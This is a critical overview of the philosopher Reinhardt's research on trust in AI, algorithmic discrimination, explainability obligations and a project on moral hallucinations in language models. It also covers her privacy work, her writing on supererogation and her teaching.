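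She suggests treating AI similarly, with binding standards and mandatory auditing and monitoring. Such rules protect both people who trust a system too readily and people who don't trust it at all, and they give developers a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on winning anyone's trust. Reinhardt suspects that calls for more trust sometimes take the place of strict laws. Still, she says only that institutionalised distrust "might" be what is needed.

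The argument is most convincing for systems that people can't avoid, such as the software a court uses to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is less convincing for voice assistants, which anyone who distrusts them can choose not to use.

Institutionalised distrust may itself depend on trust. Somebody has to appoint the auditors, and the public has to believe that they are honest and competent. In *Political Trust in the New Age of Autocratization* (2026), a paper on democracy in general, the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller argues that distrust has many legitimate places in a democracy, but that citizens must be able to assume that their fellow citizens are committed to democracy. Checks and balances presumably need some of this basic trust to work. Reinhardt could accept this and reply that it is safer to trust an auditor who can lose his licence than a machine that sounds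 pleasant. But audits would then mostly shift people's trust from the machine to the auditor.

### Trust or reliance

Some philosophers think the discussion rests on a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argues, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces this objection to a distinction between trust and mere reliance. Someone whose shelf collapses is disappointed, but she may feel betrayed if a friend breaks a promise, because she was counting on his goodwill or his commitment to her. A machine has neither, so on this view people can rely on it but can't trust it.

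Mark Ryan, one of the critics Freiman discusses, therefore wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Another, Joanna Bryson, argues that there is no reason to trust AI if people can hold the humans behind it to account. The critics' practical worry is that people who call a machine trustworthy may start to treat it as responsible and excuse its makers. Reinhardt's 2021 paper is close to this view in its emphasis on human responsibility.

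Defenders of trust in AI point out that people also trust guide dogs and institutions. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, replies that trust helps people cope with their vulnerability, and that this requires someone or something that can respond to being trusted. He argues that animals and institutions can respond in this way, but narrow AI systems can't. It's unclear whether this holds for chatbots, since a chatbot that takes more care when a user says a lot is at stake at least appears responsive.

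Zanotti and colleagues defend the term without claiming that machines have goodwill. They distinguish trust in AI from trust between people, but argue that in both, the one who trusts is vulnerable and the trusted party must be more than reliable. For them, AI must also have ethical features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

Their main example is software for detecting skin cancer. Some of these programs do as well as doctors in tests, or better, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin. This is a serious injustice, though a critic could say that the software is just unreliable for those patients. Their other concerns are harder to describe as unreliability. Nobody can reconstruct how the software reached a diagnosis, and it is unclear who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong.

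The defence does not fully resolve Reinhardt's complaint about an umbrella term. Zanotti and colleagues take their ethical features largely from the EU guidelines, note that the list isn't exhaustive, and decline to extract a precise definition from it. They give a good reason for having a word that covers more than reliability, but they don't explain what it should leave out.

In 2022, Reinhardt described three ways of dealing with the conflicts between principles: shortening the list, ranking its items, or questioning whether "trustworthiness" is the right word for AI. In a footnote, she declined to choose between them.

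### Trust as a political emotion

Two years later, Reinhardt and Johanna Sinn edited and introduced six articles on trust and digital technology for the *Zeitschrift für Praktische Philosophie*. According to the University of Passau's summary, Rico Hauswald rejects both the enthusiasts' view that people should trust AI once it is mature enough and the sceptics' view that they can't trust it at all. Christian Budnik describes a dilemma in medicine. If patients can trust a medical AI, they may no longer seem to need their doctor, but if they can't, their doctor is using something untrustworthy.

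Budnik examines an account by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues. As Zanotti and colleagues explain it, a doctor trusts a system when she relies on it without continuing to check how well it works. This definition makes monitoring the opposite of trust, which would make Reinhardt's contrast between trust and institutionalised distrust sharper than she made it. Katja Stoppenbrink and Eva Pöll reach a milder conclusion about blockchains, digital records that supposedly work without trust. They agree that people need less trust in a safer system, but say most blockchain users are still vulnerable and have to place a kind of institutional trust in the blockchain.

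The dispute was still open in 2025. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) define trust in general as reliance plus some "extra factor", and report disagreement about both. Some philosophers think users need transparency to establish that a system is reliable, while others look to the reliability of the computational process. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI can have the extra factor and whether it would be desirable for people to trust it. Lawmakers have gone ahead despite this disagreement, and Bareis (2024) notes in *Trust and AI* that the EU's AI Act refers to making the Union a leader in the uptake of "trustworthy AI".

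According to a short summary by the University of Passau, Reinhardt argued in a lecture at the University of Halle on 13 January 2026 that philosophers should not respond to AI by retreating to the concept of reliability alone. She said that trust must also be understood as "a political emotion", which can help people grasp what is new and complex about governing AI. She may have held this view for some time. The University of Passau had announced a talk by her in Dresden in November 2023 called "A matter of trust? Perspectives from AI-Ethics", and another in Bochum two months later with almost the same title as the Halle lecture.

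Reinhardt has thus moved away from the critics who would speak only of reliable AI, a position she had left open in 2022. She doesn't necessarily agree with Zanotti and colleagues, though. They look for trustworthiness in the features of an AI system and the way people use it, whereas an emotion belongs to the person who trusts. If the emotion is political, its object presumably includes the companies and governments that control the software, as well as the software itself. Reinhardt could then agree with Metzinger that machines have no goodwill and still take citizens' trust in AI seriously. But emotions can be misplaced, and a company can evoke them with something as simple as a friendly voice. She would still need a way to tell when people's trust in AI is justified, which she found missing from the guidelines.

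## Research and teaching as professor at Passau

At Passau, Reinhardt has moved from trust in AI to more specific moral problems. In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, a 2024 paper in *Philosophy & Digitality*, she asks which distinctions that software draws between people are wrong. While in Tübingen, she had already written a chapter with Jessica Heesen and Laura Schelenz on avoiding algorithmic discrimination.

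### Distinctions that demean

An algorithm is a finite series of steps for solving a problem, and it doesn't need a computer. Reinhardt's example is the first-aid routine of checking whether a person responds, calling for help, checking for breathing, and starting chest compressions if there is none. The rescuer has to distinguish between cases, just as software that finds cars in photographs has to distinguish cars from everything else. The Latin verb *discriminare* means to distinguish, and in that sense every algorithm discriminates. People who demand "discrimination-free" algorithms therefore need to say which distinctions they object to.

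Treating people unequally isn't always wrong either. Germany, for example, requires its president to be at least forty. Sometimes it would be wrong to treat people alike. An adult with a headache may have an aspirin, but nobody should give one to a one-year-old, who could die of a rare reaction called Reye's syndrome.

Reinhardt takes her test from the American law professor Deborah Hellman, who argued in a 2008 book that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. Whether it demeans depends on the social context, and it can demean people without leaving them worse off. Hellman's example comes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. In apartheid South Africa, black prisoners had to wear shorts, while white and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were practical in the heat, but in the English upper-class tradition that came with colonial rule, they were for small boys, so the prison was treating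 grown men as children.

Reinhardt thinks this approach suits algorithms for two reasons. First, it doesn't require victims to feel demeaned. People can get used to degrading treatment, and they often don't know when software has treated them differently from others. Second, it doesn't require anyone to intend the insult. Software has no intentions, and its developers may mean no harm. Researchers speak of "emergent discrimination" when a machine-learning system links apparently harmless data in a way that produces unfair treatment nobody planned.

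Hellman explains only briefly why demeaning people is wrong, and Reinhardt looks to Kant for a fuller answer. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant holds that every person has a lawful claim to respect from others. This duty is negative, in that it forbids actions that deny people's dignity but doesn't require anyone to admire others or have any particular feeling about them. Someone who makes a demeaning distinction withholds the respect she owes the other person.

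Reinhardt also disagrees with Hellman on two points. Hellman thinks that only someone with power over another person can demean them, whereas Reinhardt thinks an equal can do it too. Hellman also thinks demeaning someone is wrong because all people are morally equal, which makes the wrong a matter of comparison. For Reinhardt, comparison only helps people to notice the wrong, so the shorts would have been demeaning even if the white prisoners hadn't received long trousers.

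This second disagreement creates a problem, because a company whose software insulted every applicant in the same way would violate Kant's duty, but few people would call that discrimination. Kant may explain why it is wrong to demean people, but Hellman's appeal to equality better explains what is wrong with discrimination in particular.

### A hiring case and the rival view

Suppose an engineering firm ranks job applicants with software trained on its past hires, nearly all of them men. The software lowers the score of anyone with a gap of more than a year in their CV. Most of the applicants with such gaps are women who stayed at home with a child, so the software puts mothers at a disadvantage even though nobody programmed it to look for them. One of these women is well qualified but doesn't get an interview, and she never finds out why.

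On Reinhardt's view, the low score should be judged by its meaning in a society where employers have long treated mothers as half-committed workers. Against that background, the ranking plausibly demeans the woman, even though the firm had no bad intentions and she doesn't feel insulted. A rule that applicants must hold an engineering licence probably wouldn't be demeaning, even if it excluded more women than men.

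The main rival view is that such discrimination is bad because it causes harm. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, defends it for cases like this one, in which the software uses a variable that correlates with a person's group rather than the group itself. He first rejects the idea that fairness means equal statistics for different groups. If a tumour is malignant in half of the patients from one group but only a fifth of those from another, a perfect diagnostic system would give the two groups very different results, and a hospital could make the results equal only by misdiagnosing people. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time for one group and 95 per cent for the other, and nobody can improve the lower figure, making it worse for the first group would produce equality without helping anyone.

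Thomsen's account shares both advantages that Reinhardt claims for Hellman's. A person can suffer harm without knowing its cause and without anyone intending it. Reinhardt's two points therefore count against theories based on intentions or hurt feelings, but they give no reason to prefer her view to Thomsen's. She overstates her case when she calls Hellman's approach "uniquely suited" to algorithms.

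The two views lead to different conclusions if the details of the hiring case change. If the firm has more vacancies than applicants and hires everyone, the woman's low score doesn't harm her. Under a theory based only on harm, there is nothing wrong with the score, but Reinhardt can still object to it, as she does to the prison shorts. Now suppose the software rejects good applicants because it can't read a certain file format. They lose a chance at a job, but there is no history of contempt for people who use that format. Reinhardt would have to say that the firm was careless and that its carelessness was wrong for some other reason, which seems correct.

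Medical cases are harder for her view to explain. If skin-cancer software works less well on dark skin, some patients may die, and that is surely the worst thing about it. She could reply that developers who don't test their software on dark-skinned patients treat them as less important. That may be true, but her main objection would then be to the insult rather than the deaths.

Harm-based theories have their own difficulty with hiring. Thomsen imagines a university that uses software to fill exactly 100 places. Retraining the software would change who gets in, but the number of rejected applicants would stay the same. The same is true if the engineering firm interviews ten people, since a man would lose the interview that the woman gained. Thomsen answers that a rejection can do more harm to people who are already vulnerable, as individuals or as a group. This answer works for a mother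 who has been out of work for years, but less well for one with three other job offers, who also seems to have a legitimate complaint. Reinhardt explains that complaint better. Thomsen can accept her explanation, because he allows that discrimination may be bad for reasons other than harm.

Reinhardt's account also faces a problem that she doesn't discuss. Anyone in the prison could see the shorts and understand what they meant. But the developers, the employer and the applicants may all miss a pattern among hundreds of variables, and it is unclear how something that nobody has noticed can have a social meaning. She could answer, as she does about comparison, that people may discover an insult that was there all along. The rule about career gaps would then have been demeaning before an auditor found it.

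She leaves open who has the duty of respect in such cases, whether people can transfer it to technology, and whether those who witness a violation must respond. In the hiring case, the duty most obviously falls on the managers who chose to use the ranking. But they can't stop demeaning applicants if they don't know they are doing it, so they would also need a duty to check. This would give Reinhardt another argument for the mandatory audits she had already proposed in her work on trust.

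### Who owes an explanation?

Reinhardt and Oliver Buchholz published "XAI: On Explainability and the Obligation to Explain" in *Digital Society* in 2025. Buchholz, who works at ETH Zurich, also wrote *Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a book on opaque computer programs in which he is more optimistic about them than many critics are.

Whether a decision can be explained and whether someone is obliged to explain it are separate questions. An engineer may understand how a ranking came about while the firm refuses to tell the applicant anything. Or the firm may owe her reasons that nobody can give because the system is too complicated. If nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, then either the firm owes her nothing or it should not have used that system to decide about her.

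Philosophers disagree about how far such obligations go. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. They argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can serve important purposes, according to a notice from the Australian research group MINT (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025). Buijsman is more demanding in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), where he says he thinks people should avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave humans only to check the output. He would still let people use opaque software in a supporting role, even for high-risk decisions, as long as they can explain the decision itself.

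On Buijsman's view, the engineering firm couldn't simply let a recruiter approve the software's ranking. The recruiter could use software to help prepare for interviews, for instance, but would have to decide for reasons she could give the applicant. This fits Reinhardt's position in her 2021 paper on social platforms that responsibility lies with human beings. The firm would still have its duty even if a program printed a polite justification for each rejection.

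### Moral hallucinations

Language models easily produce justifications, including moral ones. Reinhardt lectured in Passau on "Morality for language models?" in June 2023, and a year later she published an article whose German title means "Language models, truthfulness and the social nature of knowledge". Truthfulness (*Wahrhaftigkeit*) means that a speaker is honest, though they may still be mistaken. People who can't check a claim often rely on the speaker's honesty, and it isn't obvious what could replace that honesty when the speaker is a chatbot.

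Reinhardt's current project is about moral errors in chatbots' answers. It runs from 1 July 2026 to the end of June 2029 as part of a DFG programme on the assessment and safe use of language models. She leads it with Annette Hautli-Janisz, who works on computational rhetoric and natural language processing.

A language model "hallucinates" when it gives an answer that sounds realistic but is false or misleading, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. The University of Passau's *DFG project 'Moral Hallucinations' investigates moral errors in large language models* defines moral hallucinations as "moral fallacies that deviate significantly from human values". Reinhardt adds that they involve "distortions in moral argumentation structures" as well as wrong information, and that they often occur when people are vulnerable, looking for advice or at a loss.

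The university gives the example of a user who asks whether keeping a promise is always a moral duty. It doesn't include a faulty answer, but a chatbot might reply that every promise is binding whatever happens, because Kant proved that false promises are wrong. Kant did argue that nobody may make a promise without intending to keep it, but it doesn't follow that someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch must leave an injured stranger in the road. A reader who doesn't know Kant could easily believe the chatbot's answer, because it names a real philosopher and a real argument.

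Reinhardt and Hautli-Janisz want to find out what characterises such answers, how their arguments are built, and how they relate to moral judgement in philosophical theories. They also ask what follows ethically if a model's moral claims are hallucinated and not just biased, and what happens when people use chatbots as moral advisers. They plan to combine conceptual work in ethics with empirical methods from computational linguistics. Their aims include detecting moral hallucinations automatically and working out how a language model could flag them itself.

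The two descriptions of a moral hallucination set different standards. An answer can depart from most people's values but rest on a good argument, as a case against slavery would have done in many past societies, or it can reach a conclusion everyone accepts through a terrible argument. People's values also differ, so a researcher who measures deviation from "human values" first has to choose which people's values to use.

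Many researchers who test language models get around this by asking a group of people for their verdicts and counting how often the model agrees. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard of this kind. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and that pooling their judgements can produce nonsense.

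The promise example can illustrate this second objection. Suppose three people agree that Anna must keep her promise if, and only if, she made it freely and nothing more important stands in the way. The first thinks both conditions hold, so she must keep it. The second thinks she made it freely but something more important has come up. The third thinks nothing more important stands in the way but someone pressured her into promising. Two of the three therefore think she made the promise freely, and two think nothing more important stands in the way, but two also think she doesn't have to keep it. Although each person is consistent, the majority views are not, so a language model that reasoned perfectly would have to disagree with the majority on at least one of these questions.

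Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range and come with adequate reasons, similar cases should get similar verdicts, and its mistakes should be reasonable. This would help the Passau project, because the chatbot's argument about Kant is bad whatever one thinks about promises. Somebody would still have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, though. Most people would reject the claim that promises to foreigners don't count, but the argument for it could be valid and go wrong only in a premise.

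Hautli-Janisz says that moral reasoning has received little attention in computational linguistics and that researchers urgently need to extend the existing tests. The survey supports her second point better than her first. The number of papers had been doubling about every 14 months, and 33 of the 69 already analysed the models' errors. Some of those distinguished getting the facts wrong from misapplying a moral principle. But only 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, and nearly all of those relied on human judges. Automatic detection would therefore be an advance, and is probably the hardest part of the project.

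Human judges may not be a reliable standard either. In some studies, people rated a language model's moral reasoning as highly as a human's, or higher. Those ratings are encouraging if the reasoning is good, but a moral hallucination is by definition an answer that sounds plausible, so ordinary readers may miss it.

Snoswell and colleagues also point out that none of the 69 papers examined whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its verdict. Analyzing the written argument can't settle this. A bad argument can mislead someone who needs advice whether or not those reasons led to the verdict, but developers who want to correct the model would need to know which is the case.

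Almost all of the tests also present the model with a neat summary of a moral problem, and only three papers tested whether it can detect when it needs more information. A good adviser who heard the question about promises would probably ask what the person had promised and what had changed since. The Passau team could miss a chatbot's failure to ask such questions if it studies only chatbots' arguments. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so these figures describe tests on models that developers have since replaced.

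### Privacy, engineers and the limits of duty

In DiversPrivat, which runs from 2023 to 2026, Reinhardt returned to the conflict between diversity and privacy that she had encountered in WeNet. People don't all face the same danger when someone misuses their data, so identical privacy settings can protect some users much better than others. In 2025 she published a paper on diversity-sensitive privacy protection with seven co-authors, including Heesen.

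The AIEP project (2024–2025) created a certificate in AI ethics for engineers. AIEP appears to stand for "AI Ethics in Practice", the project for which Passau gave her its knowledge transfer award.

Reinhardt has also written about supererogation, or acts that go beyond duty, throughout her time at Passau. An old puzzle about such acts is why running into a burning house to save a stranger is not a duty if it is the best thing a person could do. Kantians have a particular problem because Kant gives everyone a duty to help others but leaves them room to decide how and how much. A generous act that seems to go beyond duty may therefore be only one way of fulfilling it. Reinhardt had written a commentary on Kant's passages about duties of love for a 2019 volume edited by Höffe. In 2024 she published "The limits of duty and the limits of supererogation" in a German journal of moral philosophy.

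With Katharina Naumann and Marie-Luise Raters, she also edited a group of papers on feminist perspectives for the same journal and wrote a handbook chapter on these perspectives. The subject interests feminists because, for example, people may praise a son who looks after his sick father for doing more than he had to, but simply expect a daughter to do it.

### Teaching and public work

In each of her first seven semesters at Passau, Reinhardt taught a seminar on a major philosopher, according to the university. She began with Mill's *Utilitarianism* and went on to Kant, Hobbes, Aristotle, Rawls and Plato before returning to Kant. She also taught courses on migration, global justice, responsibility, bioethics and AI. In the summer of 2026 she taught seminars on trust and the ethics of AI and prepared future teachers for the state examination.

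Reinhardt organised the Passau Summer School for Applied Ethics in September 2024, where participants spent five days on Kant, digitalisation, sustainability and Europe. She led the group on sustainability. The summer school was on her teaching schedule again in 2025 and 2026. She and Jörg Noller edit a handbook on the philosophy of digitality, which they update online. She wrote its entries on ethics and on sustainability.

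Reinhardt also speaks to audiences outside the university. In April 2024, she discussed Kant's views on peace and asylum on Austrian radio. In 2022 and 2023, journalists interviewed her for several pieces on digital life after death, including chatbots designed to imitate people who have died.
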